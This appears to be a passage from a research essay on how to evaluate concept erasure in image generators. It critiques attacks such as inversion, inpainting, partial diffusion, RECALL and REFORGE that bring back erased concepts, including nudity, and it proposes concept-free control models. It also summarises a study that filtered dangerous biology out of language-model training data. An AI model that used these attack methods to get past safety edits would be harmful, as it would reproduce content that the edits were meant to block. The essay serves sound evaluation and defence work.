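The classifier results show that the noise contains information about the subject. Xiang and colleagues saw no separate clusters when they plotted their inverted noise in two dimensions, but a simple classifier separated the dog model's noise for churches from its noise for dogs almost perfectly. Zhu and colleagues also report that the noise contains faint visual features of the pictures.

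Their reconstructions depended on a deterministic sampler. As they added more randomness, human faces gradually turned into dogs. Ordinary random starting noise also produced dogs. Repeating inversion attacks with a little randomness might therefore be useful, since a model that lacks the concept should drift towards subjects it has learned. An evaluator would need to run the control with the same amount of randomness, because too much would make any model lose the supplied picture.

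Other attacks can give a different result. *Few-Shot Image Generation by Conditional Relaxing Diffusion Inversion* (2024) describes a method that guides generation with information fitted to each supplied picture. The method could not reconstruct bedrooms with a model trained on human faces, even when it applied the guidance at every step. A generator without the concept may therefore reproduce it under one attack but not another, so the evaluator has to repeat the control for each attack.

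The effect isn't limited to diffusion models. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) searched the latent space of StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator, for points that would reproduce given photographs. Using a generator trained on faces, they reproduced pictures of cars and other non-face subjects as well as faces. Unlike diffusion inversion, this search doesn't start from a noisy copy of the picture. An attacker with enough freedom to choose the input can apparently make a generator produce images well outside its training data.

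A control model from another domain is most useful when the attack succeeds on it. If the attack makes a dog generator produce a recognisable church, it doesn't need the model to contain knowledge of churches. A failed attack is much less informative, because the dog generator also lacks knowledge of walls and windows, which an erased model should keep.

### Invented concepts

An evaluator can also avoid retraining by inventing a concept, for example by designing a strange animal in 3D software and rendering it from several angles. The evaluator could then measure a false-alarm rate by supplying these images to an existing erased model, since the model can't have learned the animal from its training data.

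A more complete version would fine-tune a copy of the generator to draw the animal, erase the animal from that copy, and then attack it. The original generator would be the concept-free control. It would share nearly all its weights with the fine-tuned and erased models, so differences in competence should be small. Fine-tuning also takes far less compute than training from scratch.

Carlini and colleagues describe a similar approach for single images. They made a pool of random-noise pictures called canaries, added some to the training data and used the rest as the comparison, so the test needed only one trained model. Some canaries reached the highest possible memorisation score after appearing only twice. But canaries can't test knowledge of a concept, because random-noise pictures have nothing in common with each other, unlike pictures of an invented animal.

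Knowledge added in a short fine-tuning run may be much easier to erase than knowledge of churches, which the generator learned from many pictures during its original training. Erasing an invented animal well would therefore be weak evidence of how well the same method works on churches. The animal would also need its own detector, and it can't be entirely new, because any design has legs, fur or some other familiar part. Testing with an invented animal seems better suited to calibrating an attack than to ranking erasure methods.

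### The same design in language models

Researchers have gone further with language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about potentially dangerous biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but each model still trained on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

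They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book questions even though they had been trained without the knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues had argued that a model could use knowledge from its prompt in this way, and this experiment provides an example.

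The study also includes a latent attack on filtered models, which lack the knowledge. The researchers used 32 separate questions to find changes to the models' internal activations that would improve their answers. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even with the filtered models, but it didn't work when the models had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers suspect the attack taught the models to guess better.

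Shortcuts like this can be effective. On the standard biology test that supplied some of the other questions, choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. An evaluator who had attacked only an unlearned model could easily have mistaken better guessing for recovered knowledge. An image classifier may allow similar shortcuts, for instance if it accepts any stone building with a tower as a church.

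The filtered models also help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models treated by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's normal activations on a chosen topic. After fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models recovered their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered ones did not. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about dangerous biology.

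On the open-book questions, however, circuit breaking stopped the models from using the answer even when the abstract contained it. A suppressed model can therefore do worse than one that never learned the subject, even though it still has knowledge that fine-tuning can bring back.

### Comparing the original, erased and concept-free models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no image or latent attack tested on both an erased generator and one trained without the concept. *UNO* comes closest, but its attack changes the model's weights. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an attack that optimises the starting noise and succeeds 70.42% of the time on average across nine erased models. It compares the resulting pictures with those from the original model.

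Shi and colleagues use a different kind of control. They take directions associated with a concept from the original model's activations and add them to the erased model's activations. For cats erased with UCE, this brought back the concept in 76% of cases, while random directions, the control, never did. This shows that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough, but not whether the cat came from the erased model or from the added direction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have put the concept together from the information they supplied. Adding the same directions to a generator that had never learned cats would help distinguish these explanations, although directions from one network may be meaningless in another.

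Suppose that an evaluator trains two generators with the same recipe, one with churches in the data and one without, then erases churches from the first. The evaluator runs the full attack, including inversion, on all three models with the same 200 new photographs of churches. These invented scores show some of the possible results:

| Original model | Erased model | Concept-free control | Most likely explanation |
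|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 74% | The supplied picture and general competence are enough |
| 80% | 76% | 20% | Most of the knowledge that the attack can detect survived |
| 80% | 45% | 20% | Some of it survived |
| 80% | 22% | 20% | The attack found little or no residual knowledge |
| 80% | 8% | 20% | The edit interferes with churches, and knowledge may remain |
| 25% | 24% | 20% | The attack is too weak to tell the models apart |

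The evaluator should first compare the original model with the control, since one has learned churches and the other hasn't. If the attack can't separate these two, as in the first and last rows, the erased model's score can't settle anything. When there is a clear gap, the evaluator can calculate how much of it remains after erasure:

$$r = \frac{a_E - a_C}{a_O - a_C}$$

Here $a_O$, $a_E$ and $a_C$ are the success rates on the original, erased and concept-free models. The second row gives (76 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 93%, and the third gives 42%. The first row gives 33%, but that figure is too uncertain to be useful because the original and the control differ by only six percentage points, with a standard error of about four points if the samples are independent.

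Even a reliable value of $r$ doesn't measure the share of knowledge that survived. The attack may need only a small part of what the original model knew, so $r$ could stay near 100% even if the erasure removed most of that knowledge. A value near zero applies only to the attack tested, so the evaluator would still want to try others, including fine-tuning.

In the fifth row, the erased model does worse than a generator that never learned churches, much as the circuit-broken language models did on open-book questions. The edit may be blocking the use of the supplied picture while leaving knowledge of churches elsewhere in the weights, so this result does not show unusually thorough erasure.

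To check for differences in competence, the evaluator can repeat the attack with photographs of something that all three models should know, such as bridges. Suppose that the models score as in the second row for churches, and that the erased model returns 88% of the bridges and the control 70%. The control is then simply worse at reconstruction, and the evaluator can subtract that difference:

$$(76 - 20) - (88 - 70) = 38 \text{ percentage points}$$

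The remaining gap is substantial but much smaller than the original 56 points. The subtraction assumes that weaker general ability lowers the control's results as much on churches as on bridges, so the comparison subject should be about as hard to reconstruct as churches. Town halls might be better than bridges, if the erasure hasn't also damaged the model's ability to draw them.

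## Limiting how much of the concept the input shows

Training a generator without churches takes thousands of GPU-hours. A way to guard against reproduction with less compute is to show the model less of the church, for instance by cutting a hole in the picture or adding heavy noise. The model then has to generate the missing part, so copying becomes a less likely explanation for a success.

Lu and colleagues ran two tests of this kind in their NeurIPS 2025 paper. They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4: ten objects, such as churches, chainsaws and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They compared seven erasure methods, five of which were ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, STEREO and gradient ascent. The other two were RECE, which repeats an edit like UCE's on embeddings that still bring the concept back, and task vectors, which fine-tune a copy of the model to draw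 the concept more often and then move the weights in the opposite direction. (The paper also has tests that supply no picture, such as adding extra noise during sampling or steering it with a classifier.)

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues call their two possible erasure mechanisms guidance-based avoidance, where the model steers away from a concept it may still know, and destruction-based removal, where the concept itself becomes unlikely. The two roughly correspond to the two terms of the guidance formula:

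$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \underbrace{\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)}_{\text{changed by destruction}} + \; w\,\underbrace{[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]}_{\text{changed by avoidance}}$$

An ordinary prompt can't distinguish the two explanations. The researchers point out that a diffusion model draws something coherent even from a random string of letters, so an unrelated picture in response to "church" fits both. A picture that already contains part of a church is a better test, because the term that doesn't use the prompt should be enough to finish the church, unless the edit has changed that term as well.

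Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models generated instead of the erased concept as the edit got stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one substitute. With ESD, the images changed more abruptly and became more varied. This fits the distinction, though they concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

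The distinction is useful for describing edits, but it doesn't quite match whether a model still has knowledge of the concept. A model may be very unlikely to draw a church even though its weights still hold most of what it learned about churches. Lu and colleagues seem to recognise this in the final abstract, which describes destruction as "potentially removing it entirely".

These are their classification results, as the percentage of images in which a classifier finds the concept:

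| Model | Ordinary prompt | Inpainting | Original model runs 5 of 50 steps | Original model runs 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
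| Task vectors | 2.2 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

### Filling a hole in a picture

For the inpainting test, the researchers used the original model to generate pictures of each concept, then covered a central square in each picture for the erased model to fill. They reason that a model with no knowledge of the concept shouldn't be able to fill the square correctly.

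For gradient ascent, the concept appeared in 0.6% of images from ordinary prompts and in 61.7% of inpainted images. But the classifier received the full inpainted image, and the square covers only 19% of it. If the picture shows a church, the steeple may be visible above the square and the churchyard below it. The classifier can recognise the church from those parts even if the model fills the square with a hedge.

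The paper gives good evidence that this happened. Lu and colleagues write that STEREO and gradient ascent "produce little to no meaningful inpainting", yet the classifier found the concept in more than 60% of those models' images. Most of these detections presumably came from the part of the picture that the models left unchanged.

The published results don't include the classifier's score on the masked pictures before any model fills them, so they don't show whether the erased models made the pictures more or less recognisable by filling the hole. If that score was 60%, the original model's filling added about 18 percentage points, UCE's added 9 and gradient ascent's added 2, which would be a useful result. If it was 70%, every erased model's filling made the pictures less recognisable.

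Even the differences between methods may have little to do with the erased concepts. Gradient ascent, STEREO and task vectors have the three lowest inpainting scores and, in the same order, the three lowest scores on unrelated concepts. A model that has become worse at drawing in general will probably inpaint badly whatever the picture shows.

#### Scoring only the filled part

Lu and colleagues recognized the problem and also computed a CLIP score inside the mask, which measures how well the filled square matches the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, and the erased models scored between 22.7 (STEREO) and 26.9 (UCE). This is a much better measure because the untouched part of the picture can't raise it directly.

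It changes the ranking too. ESD-u scored 23.9 inside the mask and gradient ascent 24.8, although ESD-u had the higher classification accuracy. Lu and colleagues treat gradient ascent as a case of destruction and ESD-u as a case of avoidance, so one would expect ESD-u to fill the hole with more of the concept. (The scores vary by two or three points from image to image, so a gap of 0.9 may not mean much.)

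The surroundings can still affect the score indirectly, by indicating what belongs in the hole. If the visible part contains the edges of a stone wall and half of a pointed window, any competent generator can extend them inwards, and CLIP may well score the result as church-like. The setting alone can be enough to suggest the object. If a person is hanging from cords in an empty sky, the missing object is probably a parachute. *Common Inpainted Objects In N Out of Context* (2026), which introduces a dataset of edited photographs, includes a task of predicting an object from its surroundings.

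It's also unclear which CLIP score would mean the concept is absent. Gradient ascent scored 24.3 on ordinary prompts, where the classifier found almost nothing, so its 24.8 inside the mask probably doesn't indicate much recovery. But whole images and small crops aren't directly comparable, because the middle of a correct image of a church may be a plain wall. The evaluator could calibrate the score by running CLIP on the same square of the uncovered pictures, and on squares filled by a generator that never learned the concept.

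The result also depends on which network fills in the masked part of the image. The appendix describes the inpainting pipeline as based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the erased models are edits of version 1.4. *Towards Enhanced Image* (2025) explains that the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion has extra input channels for the masked picture and the mask. An ordinary erased network lacks these channels, so an evaluator can either use it unchanged and paste the visible part back in at each step, or combine it with weights from a separate inpainting model. The combined network would contain weights that the erasure never edited, and these may encode the concept.

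### Finishing an image that the original model started

In the other test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. Ordinary prompting corresponds to zero steps by the original model. For UCE, accuracy rises from 4.4% at zero steps to 42.7% at 5 and 62.1% at 10. For STEREO, it rises from 0% to 3.2% and 21.2%, and for gradient ascent from 0.6% to 1.1% and 3.2%.

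If the original model ran all 50 steps, the score would be its usual 78%, because the erased model would have no steps left to run. Replacing the erased model with a generator that had never learned the concept would also give 78%. The score must therefore rise at some point, so the useful measurement is how early it rises.

The latent at the handover looks like static, but it contains more of the picture than its appearance suggests. Under the usual noise schedule of Stable Diffusion v1.4, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is about 0.014 after 5 of 50 steps and 0.037 after 10. The latent then resembles a mixture in which the picture has a weight of $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$, or 0.12 and 0.19 respectively, and the noise has a weight of nearly 1.

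But a large shape covers many entries, and the noise in neighbouring entries is unrelated. Averaging over an 8 × 8 block of the latent (64 × 64 pixels) therefore shrinks the noise eightfold, to about 0.12, and leaves large shapes almost unchanged. With this averaging, the outline is roughly as strong as the noise after 5 steps and about one and a half times as strong after 10. A trained denoising network is very good at this kind of averaging.

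The outline comes from the original model, which retained the concept and was given the prompt. STEREO's score rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model runs five more steps, with nothing else changed. The STEREO model may have used knowledge that was previously inaccessible, or it may have refined a shape that was already recognisable. Lu and colleagues describe STEREO as surprisingly reproducing the concept, which is consistent with both explanations.

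The comparison between methods is more informative, because all the erased models start from the same kind of latent. After 10 steps, the UCE model finished 62.1% of the images successfully and the gradient ascent model 3.2%, so the latent alone doesn't determine the result. The gradient ascent model still draws unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. Gradient ascent evidently had an effect specific to the erased concepts that UCE lacked.

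It is still unclear whether finishing the image takes knowledge of the concept. A generator never trained on images of garbage trucks probably could not finish one from a latent that is nearly all noise. A generator never trained on churches would be more likely to succeed, because the classifier might label a town hall with a tower as a church. The answer could well differ among the 13 concepts, and an average over all of them would hide this.

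A low score also has more than one explanation. According to Lu and colleagues, the test uses the original prompt to recover concepts, so the edited model may steer away from the church in its input during the remaining 40 steps. A generator without the concept would not be expected to do this and might even score higher. Also running the remaining steps with an empty prompt would help distinguish active steering from missing knowledge.

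(RECE's CLIP score is 28.82 after both 5 and 10 steps, although its accuracy rises by nearly nine points. This looks like a copying error, so the accuracies are the safer figures.)

#### The earlier version of the test

Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had already used this handover in *Unlearning or Concealment?*, where they called it partial diffusion. They tested five methods, including ESD-x and ESD-u, and varied $\psi$, the original model's share of the 100 steps, from 0.001 to 0.55. The original model runs no steps at the lowest value, because 0.1 of a step rounds down to zero, and 55 steps at the highest.

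Some concepts returned at low values of $\psi$. Nudity reappeared at $\psi = 0.089$ in a model erased with ESD-u, and Van Gogh's style reappeared by $\psi = 0.25$ in a model erased with ESD-x. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the erasure methods hide concepts rather than remove them.

However, their theoretical argument doesn't support this. One proposition is that for some value of $\psi$ between 0 and 1, the erased model will probably produce the concept. This is true of any competent generator, since at $\psi = 0.99$ the original model has already generated the church and the other model only has to remove the last of the noise. Another proposition is that the erased model can still generate the concept from a latent that contains significant information about it, which can fairly be called reproducing the input.

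Their standard for successful erasure has the same problem. It requires the probability of producing the concept to be close to zero from every intermediate latent, even one that an attacker has altered. Near the end of sampling, the latent is practically a finished picture, so a model given a latent of a nearly complete church could meet the standard only by ruining the picture.

The sweep is the most valuable part of the study, but the scores lose most of its detail through averaging. To compute the Concept Confidence Score (CCS), the researchers train a classifier to tell the original model's images from the erased model's, then average its output over images with different values of $\psi$. The score therefore depends on how many high values the evaluator includes. The classifier can also use any difference between the two sets of images. If the original model usually places a figure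 in the centre, an image that inherits this composition may count as "original" even if the figure is clothed.

This may explain a conflict in the paper's results for the prompt "A nude model" and the SDD method. The researchers write that the sample images show the concept "has been successfully forgotten", but the same prompt has a CCS of 0.61 to 0.70, depending on the classifier, a range they read as failed erasure.

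The formulas raise further doubts. Sharma and colleagues define the CCS for erased concepts as the average of $1 - P(\text{original})$, so a high value should mean good erasure, but they mark low values as better. Their Concept Retrieval Score (CRS) compares features $f$ of each test image $p_i$ with those of an image $u_i$ from the erased model:

$$\mathrm{CRS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\big(\cos(f(p_i), f(u_i))\big)$$

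A cosine can't exceed 1, and the arctangent of 1 is $\pi/4$, so the CRS can't exceed 0.5 even if the images are identical.

#### The test as an audit

In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use these scores as their main evidence that erased concepts survive. On SDXL, they report a CRS of 0.11 to 0.26 for existing methods and 0.79 to 0.85 for their own, AVCE. The published formula cannot give values above 0.5, so they must have computed the score differently.

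They interpret the low scores as a sign that the concepts remain in the network. For their object test, a simpler explanation is that the methods had hardly erased anything. After an attempt to erase ten objects at once, the models they audited with existing methods still produced the objects from ordinary prompts 64% to 78% of the time, compared with 87% for the original model. Ordinary prompts were therefore enough to show that these models retained the concepts, without a latent test.

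AdvUnlearn can be used to check the audit because it leaves the denoising network unedited. If the audit measured the knowledge left in that network, AdvUnlearn should do no better than methods that edit it. Yet its CCS for objects was 0.69, better than ESD's 0.85 (lower is better). The prompt might explain the difference. Deng and colleagues describe the audit as bypassing the text, but in Sharma's algorithm the erased model receives the prompt at every remaining step.

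AVCE's good scores should also be read with some caution, because its training uses signals modelled on the audit. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on a single auditing protocol.

### Measuring a dose-response curve

Any single mask size or handover point is arbitrary. Every model succeeds if the input shows too much of the concept and fails if it shows too little. An evaluator can instead vary the amount shown in steps and plot the success rate at each level. The plot needs four curves, one each for the original model, the erased model, a concept-free control and the input itself.

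#### Noise strength as a dial

Image-to-image generation, a standard feature of diffusion software, has a strength setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the user's picture is preserved. The software encodes the picture, adds random noise up to the point in the schedule that matches the strength, and has the model denoise it from there. With 50 steps and a strength of 0.6, the model runs the last 30. The picture comes back almost unchanged at low strengths, but the model has to generate most of it at high strengths.

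This avoids two problems with the other tests. The original model isn't needed to prepare the input, so the evaluator can use new photographs. The noise is also random and independent of the picture, so every model can start from the same latents. Inversion instead uses the erased network to compute the noise from the picture.

Random noise also makes it possible to limit how much information gets through. If the entries of the clean latent have an average square of 1, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives

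$$I(z_0; z_t) \;\le\; -\frac{D}{2}\log_2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)$$

where $D$ is the number of entries. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, with $D = 16{,}384$ and the usual noise schedule, this works out as follows:

| Strength | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Most information about the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.50 | about 17,000 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.76 | about 6,600 bits |
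| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.92 | about 2,100 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.98 | about 450 bits |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | about 55 bits |

Inverted starting noise can hold 262,144 bits, so even a moderate strength restricts the input drastically. This limits detail but doesn't keep out the concept's identity, because picking one object from a list of 1,000 takes only 10 bits. Even at full strength, a faint trace of the picture remains, mostly its overall colour and brightness.

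#### A worked example

Suppose that an evaluator takes 200 new photographs of churches and runs them through three models at five strengths, with an empty prompt. All the success rates in this table are invented:

| Strength | Input alone | Concept-free control | Erased model | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 78% | 82% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 42% | 60% | 70% |
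| 0.8 | 12% | 11% | 24% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

At a strength of 0.2, all the models succeed because the church is plainly visible in the input. An evaluator who tested only this level would report a 90% attack success rate and learn nothing about the erasure. At 1.0, even the original model fails, since without a prompt little steers it toward drawing a church.

The models perform differently at the middle levels. At 0.6, the erased model beats the control by 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about five, and the original model beats the control by 28. The erased model therefore keeps about 64% of the original's advantage over a generator without the concept. The erased model beats the input by 25 points, but 7 of those come from general competence, as measured by the control.

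Evaluators could also compare the strengths at which each model's success rate falls to 50%. Drawing straight lines between the points gives 0.56 for the control, 0.66 for the erased model and 0.71 for the original. The erased model is again about 64% of the way from the control to the original. This comparison uses more of the curve, so it depends less on which level evaluators choose.

The evaluator should still fix the strength levels and the way results are summarized in advance, or choose them on one set of photographs and test on another. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to report whichever strength gives the largest gap. Repeating each photograph with several draws of noise would also help distinguish a church that comes back nearly every time from one that came back once by luck.

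#### Scoring the input

To get the input score for a masked picture, the evaluator fills the hole with a flat colour or a blur of the surroundings and runs the classifier. Trying more than one filling helps, because a grey square could distort the classifier's output and make the input look less informative than it is.

It is harder to measure how much of the concept a noised latent shows. Decoding one gives coloured static, and an ordinary classifier would find nothing in it even if the outline of a steeple were still there. A classifier trained on latents at the same noise level is a fairer choice. Even a simple linear classifier found the subject in the dog-face generator's inverted noise. A high input score shows that the information was available to the generator, but doesn't prove that the generator used it.

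An evaluator can also use masks to vary how much of the church the input shows, but should measure the share of the church that is hidden, not the share of the picture. A central square covers most of a distant church but very little of one that fills the frame. If the mask hides the whole church and leaves only its setting, any church in the output comes from the model or from its inference about what such a place usually contains.

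The useful range of noise levels will differ between concepts. Nudity and churches are recognisable from coarse shapes, which survive a lot of noise. A celebrity's identity depends on fine detail, so some noise levels should leave a face clearly visible but hide whose it is. Given such an input, a generator that never learned what Taylor Swift looks like would presumably draw some other woman. If an erased model kept drawing Swift, copying the input would be a poor explanation.

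## Reference-image attacks and what the image does alone

Masking an image or adding noise to it leaves the erased model less of the concept, such as a church, to copy. Reference-image attacks supply a whole picture of the concept, usually with a prompt that names it. A high success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate the picture achieves by itself, before any optimisation.

### RECALL

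The best-documented attack of this kind is RECALL, from *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026. RECALL adjusts a heavily noised copy of a reference picture until the concept-erased model responds to the copy much as it does to the reference. It then gives the model the adjusted copy and an ordinary prompt for the concept.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods on four concepts, so they attacked 40 erased versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used 142 prompts for nudity and 50 for each of the others, but only one reference picture per concept, which they made with other generators. They also ran four simpler conditions without any optimisation. These are the success rates, averaged over the ten methods:

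| Concept | Prompt alone | Picture alone | Prompt and random picture | Prompt and unmodified picture | RECALL | Gain over prompt and unmodified picture | Gain over best simple condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 24.3% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 80.8% | 53.0 points | 53.0 points |
| Van Gogh's style | 59.6% | 0% | 26.2% | 37.2% | 97.4% | 60.2 points | 37.8 points |
| Church | 26.4% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 34.6% | 73.6% | 39.0 points | 39.0 points |
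| Parachute | 19.0% | 83.2% | 15.4% | 69.2% | 97.0% | 27.8 points | 13.8 points |

(The paper prints 73.4% for RECALL on churches, but the ten scores average 73.6%.)

The averages hide large differences between methods. Each cell below gives the success rate in percent for the picture alone, then for the prompt with the unmodified picture, then for RECALL:

| Erasure method | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church | Parachute |
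|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 / 13 / 72 | 0 / 10 / 92 | 4 / 46 / 96 | 20 / 94 / 100 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 18 / 59 / 100 | 0 / 18 / 100 | 18 / 66 / 100 | 92 / 98 / 100 |
| SPM | 13 / 42 / 96 | 0 / 42 / 100 | 20 / 66 / 98 | 96 / 88 / 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4 / 7 / 61 | 0 / 10 / 92 | 8 / 4 / 62 | 88 / 52 / 94 |
| MACE | 6 / 11 / 72 | 0 / 24 / 100 | 16 / 10 / 50 | 92 / 72 / 100 |
| RECE | 14 / 15 / 60 | 0 / 32 / 100 | 18 / 4 / 46 | 86 / 48 / 88 |
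| DoCo | 4 / 40 / 92 | 0 / 42 / 98 | 12 / 60 / 98 | 96 / 50 / 98 |
| UCE | 12 / 18 / 77 | 0 / 74 / 100 | 20 / 8 / 68 | 90 / 60 / 96 |
| Receler | 6 / 20 / 79 | 0 / 24 / 92 | 16 / 2 / 20 | 88 / 32 / 94 |
| ConceptPrune | 13 / 52 / 99 | 0 / 96 / 100 | 20 / 80 / 98 | 84 / 98 / 100 |

For parachutes, the reference image accounts for most of RECALL's success. Excluding ESD, the image alone averages 90.2% and RECALL averages 96.7%, so the prompt and the optimisation together add about 6.5 points.

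RECALL's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Against Receler, it beats the prompt with the unmodified picture by 62 points, but it beats the picture alone by only 6. The prompt names the parachute, which presumably causes the edit to steer generation away from what the picture shows. Adding the prompt lowered the success rate for seven of the ten methods, so an evaluator who reports only the combined condition will underestimate what the picture can do alone. For churches, RECALL's 20% success rate against Receler is ten times the 2% for the prompt with the unmodified picture, but only two images better than the picture alone.

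ESD shows the opposite pattern. The edited model generated parachutes in 20% of cases from the image alone, 4% from the prompt alone, and 94% from the two together. This edit may have changed how the network behaves without a prompt, but that doesn't explain why naming the erased concept would help so much.

AdvUnlearn is again a useful check because its denoising network is unedited. Given only the picture, it returned 88% of the parachutes, and eight of the nine edited networks returned between 84% and 96%. Evidently, this condition can't be used to distinguish most of the edited networks from an intact one.

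In the Van Gogh tests, by contrast, the reference picture alone never produced his style in any of the ten models, and adding it to the prompt lowered the average success rate from 59.6% to 37.2%. Copying the reference is therefore a poor explanation for RECALL's 97.4%. But the prompt alone succeeded 98% of the time against both UCE and ConceptPrune, so there was hardly anything left to recover in those two models. The scoring was also lenient, counting an output as a success if Van Gogh was among the classifier's ten most likely styles, which makes the picture's score of zero rather suspicious. Running the classifier on the reference itself would show whether it recognises Van Gogh's style there.

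#### Repeated chances

For nudity and churches, RECALL beats every simple condition by a wide margin. Part of this may come from how often it gets to try. The attack can run for up to 50 steps and stops as soon as the concept appears, while the unmodified picture seems to get one attempt per prompt. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

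$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For nudity and ESD, the prompt with the unmodified picture succeeds 13.4% of the time. At that rate, at least one of nine independent attempts would succeed about 73% of the time, and RECALL scored 72%. In practice, matching RECALL would take more than nine attempts, because some prompts are harder than others and successive attempts resemble each other. Still, the comparison would be fairer if the unmodified picture were given as many attempts as RECALL, each with fresh noise.

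Liu and colleagues found that most successes come in the early steps and took this as evidence of efficiency. Repeated attempts with no optimisation would produce the same pattern, since easy prompts succeed first.

#### How much of the picture gets through

The random-picture condition is meant to be neutral, but it scored below the prompt alone for all four concepts. A picture of static apparently disturbs the generation, so this condition is easy to beat.

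The result also suggests that the software added less noise than the published algorithm implies, which would have left the model more to copy. The algorithm adds noise to the supplied picture all the way to the last step, which would leave almost nothing of it. If the software had done this, a random picture should have made little difference, and a picture of a parachute should rarely have returned a parachute without a prompt.

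#### Changing the reference

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with three other pictures of nudity and three of churches from the internet. Against ESD, the success rate was 72% to 87% for nudity and 92% to 96% for churches. They correctly conclude that RECALL doesn't depend on a specific image, but all of these pictures show the concept, so the concept in the output could have come from the picture itself.

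In a more revealing test on nudity, they also tried two pictures of people in swimwear, one of a clothed person and one of a bird. The swimwear pictures worked better than the other two, whose results approached those of the prompt alone. If the optimisation could bring back residual knowledge from any starting picture, the bird should have worked too. But a relevant picture could also help by directing the search towards knowledge still in the weights, so the test doesn't settle where the nudity came from.

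They also cite diversity as evidence against copying. RECALL's successful outputs vary much more than those from the picture alone, and about as much as those from prompts. But the picture-alone runs all use the same picture and no text, while RECALL gets a different prompt each time, so some of the added variety may come from the prompts. The prompt with the unmodified picture is a better comparison, and RECALL's outputs were also more varied than those. This is evidence against RECALL copying the whole reference, but an attack could still copy one object from it, such as a parachute, and change the background.

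### REFORGE

*REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar attack for people who can't see the erased model's weights. The attack reduces a reference picture to rough patches of colour, then uses a public stand-in model to bring the result closer to the reference in the areas that matter most for the concept. The attacker may call the erased model at most ten times.

The study covers six erasure methods and three concepts. Each cell gives the success rate for the prompt alone, then for REFORGE, with the gain in percentage points:

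| Erasure method | Nudity | Parachute | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.0 → 65.3 (+33.3) | 15.6 → 93.3 (+77.8) | 58.3 → 64.6 (+6.3) |
| UCE | 54.7 → 69.3 (+14.7) | 6.7 → 71.1 (+64.4) | 100 → 97.9 (−2.1) |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.7 → 62.7 (+58.0) | 4.4 → 57.8 (+53.3) | 14.6 → 20.8 (+6.3) |
| DoCo | 76.0 → 89.3 (+13.3) | 46.7 → 91.1 (+44.4) | 70.8 → 83.3 (+12.5) |
| MACE | 24.0 → 14.7 (−9.3) | 6.7 → 11.1 (+4.4) | 83.3 → 83.3 (0) |
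| ConceptPrune | 94.7 → 98.0 (+3.3) | 95.6 → 97.8 (+2.2) | 100 → 100 (0) |
| Average | 47.7 → 66.6 (+18.9) | 29.3 → 70.4 (+41.1) | 71.2 → 75.0 (+3.8) |

REFORGE doesn't include results for the unmodified reference image or the rough colour version before optimisation. We can calculate only its gain over the prompt alone, which includes any effect the image would have had without optimisation.

The gain is by far the largest for parachutes, which an unmodified picture brought back 83% of the time in RECALL's tests. For Van Gogh, where an unmodified picture did nothing, REFORGE adds about four points. This is the pattern one would expect if the picture were responsible for much of the gain, but it doesn't prove that the parachutes are copies, because the two studies used different pictures and settings.

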